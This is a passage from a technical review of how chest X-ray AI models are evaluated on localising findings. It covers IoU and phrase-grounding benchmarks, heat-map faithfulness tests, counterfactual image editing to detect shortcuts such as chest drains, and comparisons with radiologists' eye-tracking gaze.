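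*CheXthought* (2026) reports a higher figure, a mean IoU of 0.60 over 56,248 pairs, for the overlap between regions that readers marked as attended to. These regions are not tight boxes around a finding. The median IoU was 0.619 for images with no finding and 0.624 for pleural effusion, so the overlap seems to reflect where people generally look on a chest X-ray more than where the disease is.

A mean IoU of 0.45 may therefore be as good as a second radiologist would manage. A score of 0.60 is not evidence that a model locates disease better than radiologists do. If the training and test boxes come from the same readers, the model can learn how large those readers tend to draw their boxes, which an equally skilled radiologist from another hospital could not have learned. Small differences between models in this range may have little to do with how well they find disease. Radiologists agree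 well on the heart, however, so 0.45 would be a poor score there.

### Findings that a box fits badly

Pulmonary oedema, fluid spread through the lung tissue, often has no edge to draw a box around. Prakash and colleagues did not have it boxed. Coelho de Castro and colleagues told their radiologists to draw no boxes if they would cover more than half the image. In their dataset, PadChest-GR, 11.7% of the 7,037 positive findings have no box. These are often diffuse or chronic conditions, such as thin bones or over-expanded lungs. Overlap scores leave these findings out, so they don't measure how well a model handles them.

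A bounding box around a long, thin object such as a feeding tube has to cover the object's full length and width, so most of the area inside is not tube. A model's box could overlap well with this one even if the model has the tip of the tube in the wrong place, and the tip's position is what matters to the patient.

An absent finding, as in "No pneumothorax", leaves nothing to box. Phrase grounding usually assumes that the finding in the phrase is present, as the MAIRA-2 paper points out, so it doesn't test whether a model would draw a box around a pneumothorax that does not exist. In PadChest-GR, 3,422 sentences describe absent findings. Together with the positive sentences that have no box, they make up about four in ten of its finding sentences.

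A high overlap score can mislead when a finding depends on a measurement, as an enlarged heart does. Suppose a chest is 800 pixels wide on a PA film, so a normal heart is at most 400 pixels wide. A heart 380 pixels wide is normal and one 420 pixels wide is enlarged, yet boxes of equal height around the two would overlap with an IoU of 0.90. Drawing a box around the heart is easy in both cases, but the diagnosis requires a comparison with the ribs on either side, which lie outside the box.

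Bounding boxes are poorly suited to findings that depend on a comparison with an earlier X-ray. If an effusion has cleared since the last X-ray, the current image has nothing to box. If it has grown, the box marks the fluid and not the growth. Prakash and colleagues tested seven image-text models using heat maps that score how well each patch of an image matches a phrase. Their measure, pixel AUROC, is the chance that a random pixel inside the box has a higher value than one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. One of the models, BioViL-T, scored 0.763 for phrases about whether a finding was present. When the researchers removed the presence component and kept only the change, such as "worse" or "improved", the seven models scored between 0.45 and 0.57. The maps could locate the disease to some degree, but hardly the change. Radiologists also struggle to judge change, and two of them chose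 the same one of five labels in only 54.8% of 305 cases.

### Scoring well from the usual location

Some findings occur in nearly the same place in everyone, such as an enlarged heart or, in upright patients, a pleural effusion. A program could therefore ignore the X-ray, answer every request for a left effusion with the same average box, and still score a hit. If that box runs from x 580 to 820 and from y 550 to 850, it shares 50,000 pixels with the reference in the invented patient, and the two together cover 82,000. The IoU is 0.61, which counts as a hit at the 0.5 threshold.

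Qiu measured how well a box can score from typical position alone on real X-rays, using 984 boxes from ChestX-ray14, an older public collection. The study tested classifiers, which output only a probability for each finding, so it derived boxes from their heat maps. For each predicted box, Qiu created three controls of the same size: one shifted, one placed at random and one fixed at the centre of the image. Qiu then compared the classifiers with the strongest control for each finding. A box needed an overlap of only 0.1 to count as a hit.

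For an enlarged heart, a fixed box hit every time, so the test could not distinguish a good model from one that ignored the image. On one classifier, class activation mapping, a standard way of making heat maps, had an average hit rate of 48% across eight findings. The strongest control averaged 37%, so most of the score required no information about where the disease was. Two standard heat-map methods reliably beat their controls on only two to four of the seven findings other than enlarged heart, depending on the classifier and the measure.

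To check whether the controls were too hard to beat at such a loose threshold, Qiu gave radiologists the same test on CheXlocalize, treating one group's outlines as predictions for the other's. The radiologists beat the control on four to seven of the seven or eight usable findings, depending on the scoring rule. On the same images, the standard heat-map methods beat it on two or three. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists because it covers only findings that both groups had marked, but it shows that the test can be passed.

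These results are about heat maps from classifiers, and boxes that a vision-language model writes as coordinates may do better. Qiu found no earlier study of this kind on chest X-rays that used position controls. The right control for phrase grounding would be to give the model the phrase without the X-ray and score the box it writes. A phrase such as "left retrocardiac opacity" already gives the location, so the score without the image could be substantial. The published comparisons on MS-CXR by Chen and colleagues and the MAIRA-2 team are with other trained models.

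### Scoring a whole report and its boxes

Phrase grounding gives the model a finding to locate, while grounded report generation requires it to write the findings itself and box each one that has a location. Microsoft's MAIRA-2 produces a list of sentences, each describing at most one finding and accompanied by zero or more boxes.

The team's scoring method, RadFact, first checks the text. A language model, Llama3-70B, compares the generated sentences one at a time with the radiologist's report, decides whether the report supports each one, and lists the supporting sentences. Logical precision is the share of generated sentences that the radiologist's report supports, and logical recall is the share of the radiologist's sentences that the generated report supports. In the team's own check, Llama3-70B judged support correctly 92% of the time.

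A sentence then passes the box check if at least half the area of its boxes lies inside the boxes of its supporting sentences. Grounding precision is the share of generated sentences with boxes and correct text that pass. Spatial precision is the same share among all generated sentences with boxes, so a sentence with incorrect text counts as a failure.

Suppose the model writes two boxed sentences about the invented patient, one correctly describing the left effusion and one describing a nonexistent nodule. If the effusion box is 50 pixels off, 75% of it lies inside the reference box, so it passes. Grounding precision is then 1 out of 1 and spatial precision is 1 out of 2. If the model draws the 300-by-700 box instead, only 29% of it lies inside, and both scores fall to zero. For the recall scores, half of the reference box must lie inside the model's box, and the 300-by-700 box passes easily.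 A tiny box inside the effusion would pass on precision and fail on recall.

| MAIRA-2 on two test sets | GR-Bench (US hospitals) | PadChest-GR (Spain) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1,231 | 915 |
| Logical precision / recall | 74% / 73% | 56% / 51% |
| Grounding precision / recall | 69% / 91% | 80% / 77% |
| Spatial precision / recall | 34% / 34% | 37% / 24% |

On GR-Bench, grounding recall was 91% but grounding precision was 69%, which suggests that the boxes tend to be too large. The spatial scores are the most concerning because only about a third of the boxed sentences were both true and well placed. Grounding precision alone would not reveal this because it excludes false sentences.

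RadFact weights all errors equally, so missing a large pneumothorax lowers the score as much as missing a healed rib fracture. It also counts a partly correct sentence as wrong, such as one that correctly reports a pneumothorax but not that it has improved.

### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

CheXlocalize was an early large test of heat maps against radiologists' outlines on chest X-rays. Saporta and colleagues found that the maps did worse than a separate group of radiologists. *XBENCH* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to seven CLIP-style models, which learn to match images with text and do not write answers. It covers 12,601 cases and 36 findings from seven datasets, including CheXlocalize and VinDr-CXR.

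CARZero, the best model overall, scored 62% on the pointing game on ChestX-ray14 and 39% on VinDr-CXR, averaged over findings. Its mean IoU was 28% and 22%. The original CLIP, trained on general images from the web, scored 7% and 2% on the pointing game. CARZero's results varied widely by finding. On ChestX-ray14, its hottest point fell inside the box for 99% of enlarged hearts, 60% of effusions and 24% of nodules. Given Qiu's fixed-box result, the 99% is weak evidence that CARZero uses the image to locate the heart.

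Luo and colleagues found that models with better disease recognition also tended to score higher on the pointing game (R² = 0.92). They compared only seven models, so this may mostly reflect the gap between those trained on chest X-rays and those trained on broader material. The link is weaker within a model, and some models recognised small findings, such as nodules and calcifications, well but located them poorly.

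Turning a heat map into a region requires a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can change the result more than a new method does. Qiu kept all pixels above a set fraction of the map's range and drew a box around the largest connected patch. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, boxes from class activation mapping typically had 5.9 times the area of the radiologist's. A box that large cannot have an IoU above 0.17. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 increased hits at an IoU of 0.1 from 53% to 59% but reduced hits at 0.5 from 14% to 7%. Luo and colleagues report Dice both at a fixed cut-off and at the best one found by a search. The search raised Dice by as much as 11.8 percentage points, and they describe no separate set of images for choosing the cut-off.

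Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, scored heat maps for models that write answers. They used six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They kept only cases where the model answered correctly and where editing the boxed region changed the answer. On VinDr-CXR, one attention-based method had a recall of 100% but an IoU of 7.7%, which is what a box around almost the entire image would score. On Chest ImaGenome, where the anatomical boxes are large, the same method also had a recall of about 100%, but its IoU was 39%. So scores from different datasets are not comparable, even for the same method. When the researchers asked the models to mark their evidence, the IoU was 8% on both Chest ImaGenome and PadChest-GR, and 2% on VinDr-CXR.

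### Phrase grounding on MS-CXR, 2022 to 2026

*Enhancing Medical Visual Grounding via Knowledge-guided Spatial Prompts*, from April 2026, still uses MS-CXR for phrase grounding. MS-CXR scores are hard to compare because research groups split the pairs differently. The MAIRA-2 team collected scores for four models, including two grounding-only models, TransVG and MedRPG.

| Model | Test items | Mean IoU |
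|---|---|---|
| MedRPG | About 178 phrases with one box each | 59.4% |
| TransVG | The same | 58.9% |
| TransVG | 196 phrases from another division | 53.5% |
| ChEX | The same 196 | 46.5% |
| MAIRA-2 | 176 phrases from a third division | 54.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 138 of the one-box phrases | 57.2% |

TransVG's scores in its two rows differ by more than five points, a larger gap than the one between MAIRA-2 and either specialised model on the one-box phrases. The 95% interval for MAIRA-2 on 176 phrases runs from 51.3% to 58.3%. CheXagent's score of 0.627 is higher than any in the table, but it comes from a different set of items.

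CheXpercept, a June 2026 benchmark from Choi and colleagues, replaces overlap scores with questions about outlines of abnormalities. Six medical experts reviewed its 10,400 questions, which cover 2,100 X-rays. These questions depend less on how generously a particular radiologist draws, because any radiologist would call an outline that misses half the fluid wrong.

### What a good overlap score establishes

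A high score is strong evidence that a model is using the image when a blind guess would be very unlikely to match it. Suppose the lungs in the invented image fill 400,000 pixels and contain one nodule, with a reference box of 40 by 40. A box of that size placed at random in the lungs would reach an IoU of 0.5 about once in a thousand tries. A model that regularly reaches 0.5 on such nodules must be using the image to place its boxes, whereas the average box for a left effusion passed the same threshold without an image.

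A low score can therefore be better evidence than a high one. In Qiu's test, one heat-map method hit only 13% of nodules. But in each of three runs, it hit 7 to 10 nodules that its control missed, while the control hit none that the method missed, so the method's few hits are not luck. For the enlarged heart, even a perfect score would not rule out luck.

The most informative result would be the model's score for each finding, next to the scores of a blind box and a second radiologist. A model that clearly beats the blind box and comes close to the second radiologist can locate the finding when asked, so a radiologist reading the X-ray can go straight to the spot and judge whether the abnormality is there. These scores don't measure whether the model's own yes-or-no answer is correct.

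## Whether a correct box shows what the answer was based on

A good overlap score is evidence that a model can locate a finding when asked. It is tempting to conclude more than that, with an argument like this one:

1. The model's box matches the radiologist's box.
2. The model's box marks the part of the image that the model used for its answer.
3. Therefore, the answer came from the right evidence.

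*MedGround* (2026), a paper on training data for phrase grounding, comes close to this argument. It holds that a model that has to commit to a specific region must support its clinical claims with evidence from the pixels.

IoU measures only how closely the predicted box matches the reference box. Taking the box to show what the model based its answer on requires an assumption about how the model works, and that assumption can be false even when the boxes match perfectly.

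### The box and the answer are separate outputs

CheXagent's training rewards it for matching a reference box. Nobody has labels for the pixels its answers are based on, so the training cannot reward it for marking them.

The order of the outputs also matters, because a box can influence the answer only if it comes first. If the user asks for the box in a separate request, it cannot have affected the answer. If the model writes "Yes" and then a box, the answer is already fixed, and the model may generate a box that fits the "Yes". Even when the box comes first, the model still has the whole image and the question, so its answer may not depend on the coordinates.

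In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026), Chen, Shi and colleagues show how loosely a model's boxes and answers can be connected. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general open model, on only 7,765 medical questions and answers. They trained two others on the same data plus requests to locate something, one with the true boxes and one with boxes shuffled between images. The shuffled boxes have the right format but no information about location. The accuracy in the table is for SLAKE questions with short answers, such as yes or no.

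| Training | Writes a box when asked | Mean IoU | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | Yes | 0.11 | 64.6% |
| Answers only | Never, in 418 requests | None | 77.1% |
| Answers and shuffled boxes | Always | 0.02 | 79.7% |
| Answers and true boxes | Yes | 0.39 | 78.4% |

The three trained versions answered about equally well, although one wrote no boxes, one wrote useless boxes and one wrote fairly good ones. Training can clearly change the boxes and leave the answers almost untouched, so the quality of the boxes is weak evidence about what the answers were based on. A model could still use the same internal information for both. The experiment covers a single base model, most of its boxes outline organs such as the liver instead of disease, and it doesn't identify the pixels behind any answer.

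One way to make the answer depend on the box is to crop the image to it and have the model answer from the crop alone. Chen, Shi and colleagues tried this with perfect boxes on 589 questions, and accuracy on short-answer questions fell for all four models they tested. GPT-5.5 dropped from 84.8% to 66.8% and GPT-5.1 from 60.9% to 59.9%. They attribute the loss to the missing anatomy around the box, but note that models may also do worse on crops because crops look unfamiliar. Missing anatomy is certainly a problem for identifying an enlarged heart. Cropping also doesn't remove a shortcut that lies inside the box.

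### A correct box, but an answer from the chest drain

Suppose a second patient has a pneumothorax, and a doctor has already inserted a chest drain to let the air out. The model answers "Yes" to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and draws an accurate box around the air. The model may still have based its answer on the drain, which is bright, sharp-edged and much easier to see than a thin rim of air.

Image classifiers are known to use chest drains as a cue for pneumothorax. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) summarise the earlier evidence in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* One classifier's image-level AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Six models that match images with text also did better when a drain was present. When Pedersen and colleagues tested one of these models, MedCLIP, themselves, they found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812.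 However, some of their drain labels came from software, and three of the five images they inspected had a drain that the label missed. Such errors would tend to hide a gap.

Covering the radiologist's box would not show whether the model based its answer for this patient on the air or the drain. The drain's tip usually lies in the same space as the air, so the box probably contains both, and covering it would hide both. The right test removes the air from the image and leaves the drain.

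*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor et al., 2023) describes an image editor that can remove a pneumothorax from a chest X-ray while leaving the drain in place. It uses a diffusion model trained on 487,680 chest X-rays, which generates an image by removing noise step by step while following a text prompt. The user supplies an "edit" mask over the pneumothorax, a "keep" mask over the drain, and a prompt such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a stock phrase for a normal film. The editor follows the prompt only inside the edit mask and restores the original content inside the keep mask at every step. The rest of the image can change slightly, which avoids a visible seam. The keep mask is necessary because drains and pneumothoraces occur together in the training images, so an editor prompted to remove one tends to remove both.

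In CANDID-PTX, a public collection of X-rays, only 1% of images show a drain without a pneumothorax, and the test set of real images had 16 of them. The researchers used RadEdit to make 628 such images. They also edited the signs of COVID-19 out of images from a Spanish collection while leaving clues to which hospital the images came from, such as the letters that mark left and right. The correct answer for every edited image was "No".

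| Classifier | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, trained on images where a drain nearly always means pneumothorax | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, also trained to outline the air and the drain | 93.7% | 81.7% |
| COVID-19, with positive and negative training images from different sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, with all training images from one source | 74.4% | 76.0% |

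The better-trained classifiers mostly output "No" for the edited images, so the editing had removed the signs of disease they had learned to recognise. The other two classifiers still output "Yes" because they had learned to recognise the drain or the hospital. On real images, the two pneumothorax classifiers were almost equally accurate.

These classifiers output a probability rather than a written answer, but a vision-language model can make the same mistake. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a model that wrongly reported a pneumothorax and, when asked for its evidence, cited the chest drain. A radiologist could catch the error because the patient had no pneumothorax. If the patient had had one, the same reasoning would have produced a correct answer, and a separate request to locate the pneumothorax could have produced a correct box.

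### A poor box, but an answer from real signs

The opposite is also possible. Suppose a third patient has a left effusion so large that it pushes the heart to the right. The model detects the shift, answers "Yes" and draws its box around the heart. The IoU with the radiologist's box around the fluid is close to zero, even though the model based its answer on a sign that a radiologist would also use.

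Perhaps more often, a model recognises a finding but cannot write accurate coordinates for it. In tests by Chen, Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.5 answered 80.1% of the short-answer SLAKE questions correctly, but its boxes had a mean IoU of only 0.24. A box fixed at the centre of every image would have scored 0.10. GPT-5.5's boxes were not random, since it never chose the wrong side in 56 requests that named a side, whereas GPT-5.1 did so in 75% of them. A low overlap score from a model like GPT-5.5 is therefore weak evidence that it answers without using the image.

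### Early tests of saliency maps

A saliency map can look convincing and still have little to do with what the model learned. This is true even though software computes the map from the model itself, which makes it seem like better evidence than a box.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a simple test of whether a saliency map explains a network's decisions. The researchers replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, erasing what it had learned, and computed the map again. If the map barely changes, it cannot be explaining the decisions. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) applied this kind of test to eight popular methods, on networks trained to find pneumothorax and pneumonia in chest X-rays.

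*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the randomisation test is also limited, because its outcome depends on the task and the images. The researchers designed new tasks in which each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, so they knew where a correct map should be bright. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed this modified test. They wrote that for ordinary images "we have no knowledge of the 'correct' saliency maps". The same is true of X-rays, because the radiologist's outline marks the disease and the model may have used something else.

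### MedGround-Bench

Xiong, Jin and colleagues tried to supply the missing reference for chest X-rays. Their benchmark, MedGround-Bench, from May 2026, is separate from MedGround. The questions come from the boxed findings in three collections, 1,405 from Chest ImaGenome, 2,108 from VinDr-CXR and 2,657 from PadChest-GR. Each asks, "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" They put the questions to six open models, once with an instruction to answer directly and once with an instruction to think step by step. A case entered the benchmark for a given model only if it passed three steps:

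1. The model answers the question correctly.
2. RadEdit removes the finding from inside the radiologist's boxes, and the model's answer changes.
3. RadEdit edits everything outside the boxes, once with the prompt "No [finding]" and once with "No abnormality", and the model's answer stays the same both times.

Cases that passed all three steps therefore come with evidence that the answer depended on the boxed region. Six models answered 6,170 questions under two kinds of instruction, giving 74,040 answers, of which about 53% were correct. Only 3,940 answers passed all three steps, which is 5.3% of all answers and about a tenth of the correct ones.

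Accuracy poorly predicted how often a model's answers passed the filter. On Chest ImaGenome, with step-by-step answers, Gemma3-4B was right 92% of the time, but only 4.6% of its answers passed. MedGemma1.5-4B, a version of Google's Gemma trained for medicine, was right only 61% of the time, but 20.3% of its answers passed. Every question asks about a finding that is present, so a model that nearly always answers "Yes" would score well but rarely pass the filter, which fits Gemma3-4B's results.

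Xiong and colleagues then scored 11 ways of finding the evidence behind an answer. Three use the model's attention weights, which control how much each part of the input contributes at each step, and four use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Two ask the model directly, and two cover parts of the image and record how the output changes. The table gives the mean IoU with the radiologist's boxes for some of these methods and for MedFocus, their new method. All the results are for direct answers.

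| Method | Chest ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for a box around its evidence | 8.2% | 2.5% | 7.6% |
| Ask the model to name the region, then outline it with MedSAM, a segmentation program | 37.6% | 8.3% | 21.8% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| Cover small squares one at a time (occlusion) | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

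Gradient-weighted attention marked almost the whole image, so its scores roughly equal the share of the image that the radiologist's boxes cover. A method's IoU must exceed these scores before it can indicate whether the method finds the evidence. Of the 11 existing methods, only occlusion on VinDr-CXR exceeded them by a clear margin.

The most telling result came from asking the models directly for a box around their evidence. In all of these cases, the answer had changed when the boxed finding disappeared, yet the models' boxes hardly overlapped the region of that finding. Either the models could not write accurate coordinates or they had no access to what their answers depended on. Either way, the box did not record how they reached the answer. These models are small, and larger ones may write better boxes.

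Some of the poor results for heat maps came from the cut-off that turned them into boxes. When Xiong and colleagues tuned the cut-off for each method on 144 separate questions, the average score over all the datasets and models rose from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion and from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients. MedFocus, which needs no such cut-off, scored 37.9%.

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports a similar result from a different test, which hid each of 256 image patches in turn and recorded how much the answer shifted. For three versions of MedGemma on PadChest images, patches that received more attention tended to affect the answer slightly less, with correlations from −0.05 to −0.17. On VinDr-CXR, the correlations were about +0.06. The attention maps were therefore almost useless as a guide to what the answer depended on.

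Researchers could not extract attention maps from the 3-billion-parameter CheXagent, so they compared how much its answer shifted when they covered the radiologist's box and when they covered a random region of the same size. Covering the box shifted the answer far more on VinDr-CXR, but there was no clear difference on PadChest. The model's good boxes on MS-CXR therefore don't show whether its answers depend on the right region, because that varies between datasets.

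### How MedFocus works

MedFocus blacks out named parts of the chest in the image and measures how much the probability of the model's original answer drops, rather than asking the model about its evidence.

The software first locates 11 regions, including each lung, the heart and the costophrenic angles. It picks the closest match to the patient's X-ray from 16 normal X-rays on which these regions are already marked. Then it treats brightness as material and calculates how to turn the normal image into the patient's while moving the material as little as possible. This technique is called unbalanced optimal transport, where "unbalanced" means that the total amount of material can change, as it must when an effusion adds white to the image. The marks for each region move with the material, and MedSAM then cleans up the outlines.

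Next, the software blacks out the box around each region, and around four left-and-right pairs such as both lungs together. Each time, it computes

Δ = sum over the words of the output of max(0, log p(word, original image) − log p(word, blacked-out image)).

MedFocus returns the region with the largest Δ as the explanation. If no region reduces the probability of the output by more than a quarter, it returns the whole image to indicate that no single region was responsible.

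For the first invented patient, suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.90. Blacking out the heart reduces it to 0.85, so Δ is 0.06. Blacking out the left lung reduces it to 0.30, so Δ is 1.10, and MedFocus selects the left lung. If the lung's box is 300 by 700 pixels and contains the whole effusion, its IoU with the radiologist's box is 0.29. The explanation is right, but its box is much larger than the radiologist's. In practice, MedFocus selected a lung for most questions, even when the finding was a small nodule.

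Blacking out a region could change the answer just because a black rectangle looks strange. To check for this, Xiong and colleagues blacked out a box of the same size elsewhere in the image. The original answer then had a mean probability of 0.57, compared with 0.22 when they blacked out the region MedFocus had chosen. The choice of region clearly matters, although at 0.57 the rectangle itself may also have had some effect.

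The comparison with other methods favours MedFocus in two ways. First, MedFocus searches for evidence by changing the image, and the benchmark defines evidence the same way. This is reasonable, since the aim is to measure what the answer depends on. Second, and more seriously, its 11 regions come from Chest ImaGenome, where the reference boxes also outline anatomy, so its 54.3% on that dataset may partly reflect the shared set of regions. On VinDr-CXR, where radiologists boxed the abnormalities themselves, MedFocus beat occlusion by little more than one point.

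Cases in which MedFocus found no responsible region were much rarer when models reasoned step by step. Xiong and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models use the anatomy more consistently, but the length of the output could also explain the result. Δ adds up the losses over every word, and a long output has many more words than a "Yes", so many tiny losses could pass the threshold without any word depending strongly on the region.

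### What the filter and edited images can miss

Some answers failed the filter for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, so the 5.3% is not the share of answers that came from the right evidence. Diagnosing an enlarged heart requires comparing it with the ribs, so editing the area outside the box can change a sound answer. The researchers also reduced every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which would shrink a nodule 40 pixels wide in a 1,000-pixel image to about 9 pixels.

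Some answers may also have passed for the wrong reason. Xiong and colleagues told RadEdit which region to edit, but they do not describe a keep mask for drains. If part of a drain lies inside the pneumothorax box, the editor may remove it along with the air. A model that relied on that part of the drain would then change its answer and be counted as using the right evidence.

An edit may also fail to remove the finding. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist who did not know which images had been edited still saw the finding on 13 of 29 erased images. The study used X-rays, ultrasounds and other scans, and edited them with LaMa, not RadEdit. If a finding survives the edit, a model that answers "Yes" again is right, and a filter like that of MedGround-Bench would wrongly count its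 answer as independent of the region. Failed edits were only part of the explanation, because nine commercial models still reported the finding 43% of the time on the 20 erased images that the specialists accepted as free of it.

Edits can also change an answer by leaving traces. *Do 3D CT Vision-language Models See the Nodule?* (2026) compares CT scans containing artificial pneumothoraces with sham edits, which add the same noise but no air. The sham edits alone raised the pneumothorax scores of several models. Without that comparison, MedGemma 1.5 would have seemed to respond to the air. Gurram and colleagues use a similar control, filling a region of the same shape away from the finding with the same tool. The edits outside the box in MedGround-Bench serve the same purpose, but they repaint a region of a very different size and shape.

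Pérez-García and colleagues also note that when a model performs worse on images edited with their own editor, the edit may have been poor, and the model might not fail on real patients. They use a separate image-text model to filter out edits that did not change the image in the direction of the prompt, but that model may have its own biases.

### What a box is still good for

MedGround correctly argues that a box ties the model's answer to a specific place in the image. A radiologist can look there to check whether the finding is present, but this doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

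How much a radiologist learns from checking a model's boxes depends on how well the model draws them. Suppose a model reports a nodule in 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. If its box lands on the nodule in 72 of those 80, a radiologist who checks all 100 boxes will find 28 with no nodule inside, and 20 of these will be false alarms. An empty box therefore raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 20% to 71%. If the box lands on the nodule in only 8 of the 80, the radiologist will find 92 empty boxes, of which 20 are still false alarms, so an empty box raises the chance of a wrong answer only from 20% to 22%. The six models that Xiong and colleagues prompted for evidence were probably closer to the second case.

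MedGround also argues that learning to draw boxes makes a model reason better from the image. The experiment by Chen, Shi and colleagues offers little support for this. Compared with shuffled boxes, true boxes raised the score on open-ended SLAKE questions from 80.3% to 83.0% but lowered accuracy on short-answer questions from 79.7% to 78.4%. A larger set of boxes around disease, instead of organs, might have a clearer effect.

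A box can only help with findings that the model reports. If the model answers "No" for a patient with a pneumothorax, it draws no box, and nothing directs the radiologist to the missed air. A model that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax would often fail this way with untreated patients, who have no drain. A box may also make a radiologist more likely to accept a false finding.

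## What agreement with radiologists' gaze can and cannot show

A radiologist's box marks where the disease is, but not how the radiologist found it. Eye tracking records where the radiologist looks while reading the image. A match between a model's heat map and a radiologist's gaze therefore seems better evidence about the model's reasoning than a match between the model's box and the radiologist's. Several groups have trained chest X-ray models on gaze for this reason. Chen and colleagues did not compare CheXagent with gaze data, so the evidence in this section comes from other models.

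### From eye movements to a score

An eye tracker films a reader's eyes and calculates where on the screen they are looking. People see sharply only in a small central area, about the width of a thumb at arm's length, so a reader must keep moving their eyes. Each pause on one spot, called a fixation, lasts a fraction of a second before the eyes jump to the next. The sequence of fixations over a whole reading is the scanpath. *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography* (Lee, Go and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 114 fixations per scanpath in its test cases.

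To turn a scanpath into a heat map, software places a blurred spot, often about one degree of visual angle wide, at each fixation, makes the spot brighter the longer the fixation lasted, and adds the spots together. The map doesn't record the order of fixations, so two radiologists who look at the same places for the same lengths of time, but in opposite order, produce identical maps.

A reading usually covers several findings, and the eye tracker does not record which one the radiologist had in mind at any moment. Researchers infer this from the dictation. If the radiologist says "left pleural effusion," they collect the fixations from shortly before that sentence until its end. *Localization supervision of chest x-ray classifiers using label-specific eye-tracking annotation* compared many starting points for this window, including the beginning of the whole recording. GazeX, the gaze-trained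 model in *Seeing Through Experts Eyes*, uses the 2.5 seconds before the mention. Lee and colleagues tried starting points between 0.5 and 3 seconds before the sentence, and 3 seconds gave the best overlap on their validation data. The gaze attributed to a finding therefore depends partly on which window the researchers chose.

Three kinds of score compare a model with the recorded gaze:

- **Correlation** measures whether two heat maps rise and fall in the same places, from −1 to 1.
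- **Overlap** keeps only the brightest part of each map and computes the IoU of what remains.
- **Scanpath similarity** compares the sequences themselves. A common version, MultiMatch, averages separate scores for shape, direction, length, position and duration.

In *Modeling radiologists’ cognitive processes using a digital gaze twin*, Awasthi, Vu and colleagues report that MedGaze, a program that predicts a radiologist's scanpath from an X-ray and its report, had a mean IoU of 0.41, a correlation of 0.50 and a MultiMatch score of 0.80 on one dataset.

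A calculation for the invented patient with a left effusion shows what raises such scores. Suppose the radiologist looks at the X-ray for ten seconds, divided among five zones as in the table. We compare this gaze with two heat maps, each with ten units of brightness. The first is the average gaze of radiologists on other patients' X-rays, so it uses nothing from this one. The second is concentrated on the fluid.

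| Zone | Radiologist's gaze | Average gaze on other patients | Map concentrated on the fluid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right upper lung | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right lower lung | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heart and centre | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Left upper lung | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Left lower lung | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| **Correlation with the radiologist** | | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| **Cosine similarity** | | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| **Overlap of zones with 3 or more** | | 0.50 | 0.50 |

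The map that doesn't depend on the patient has the higher correlation, because most of a radiologist's gaze goes to the same places on every chest X-ray. Cosine similarity is even easier to score highly on, because it is calculated like correlation but without first subtracting each map's average. Any two maps spread broadly over the chest therefore score close to 1.

In the GazeX paper, agreement between radiologists depended strongly on the measure. The developers compared five radiologists who had each read the same 41 frontal X-rays. The mean correlation between their gaze trajectories was moderate, at 0.55 for horizontal position and 0.58 for vertical position. When the developers turned the gaze into smooth heat maps and compared those by cosine similarity, the radiologists' average agreement was above 0.90. GazeX's heat maps scored 0.89 against two of the radiologists by cosine similarity,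 and the paper describes its behaviour as comparable to agreement between experts. The 0.89 would be easier to interpret alongside the score of an average map like the one in the table.

Gaze carries information about the individual patient. Lee and colleagues built a program that picks out the fixations relevant to a finding, and its map peaked inside the radiologist's marked region for 83% of findings. When they replaced each patient's gaze record with records from other patients who had the same finding, described in the same location terms, that share fell by 28 percentage points. If a model's map matched a patient's own gaze much better than it matched such substitutes, the model would have to be using the image, or words that describe it.

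### Who the readers are

| Dataset | Readers | X-rays | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGD-CXR | 1 | 1,083 | Gaze and dictation |
| REFLACX | 5 | 2,616 | Gaze, dictation and marked abnormalities |
| MIMIC-Eye | The same 6 at most | 3,689 | The first two datasets combined |
| CheXthought | 501 | 50,312 | Cursor tracing and spoken reasoning |

Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tracked the eyes of five radiologists reading chest X-rays for *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*. According to *Eye-Guided Multimodal Fusion*, the tracker recorded gaze 1,000 times a second, and the radiologists began with a shared set of 59 X-rays before each read about 500 alone. A second shared set had 50 X-rays. The dataset can therefore show differences between radiologists only on the 109 shared X-rays, out of 2,616 in total.

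EGD-CXR records the gaze of one radiologist, so a model trained on it learns that person's habits. Awasthi and colleagues trained MedGaze on each dataset and tested it on both. On REFLACX, its correlation with the radiologists' gaze was 0.53 after training on REFLACX and 0.42 after training on EGD-CXR. The one radiologist's habits probably explain some of the gap, although EGD-CXR also supplied fewer than half as many training cases as REFLACX.

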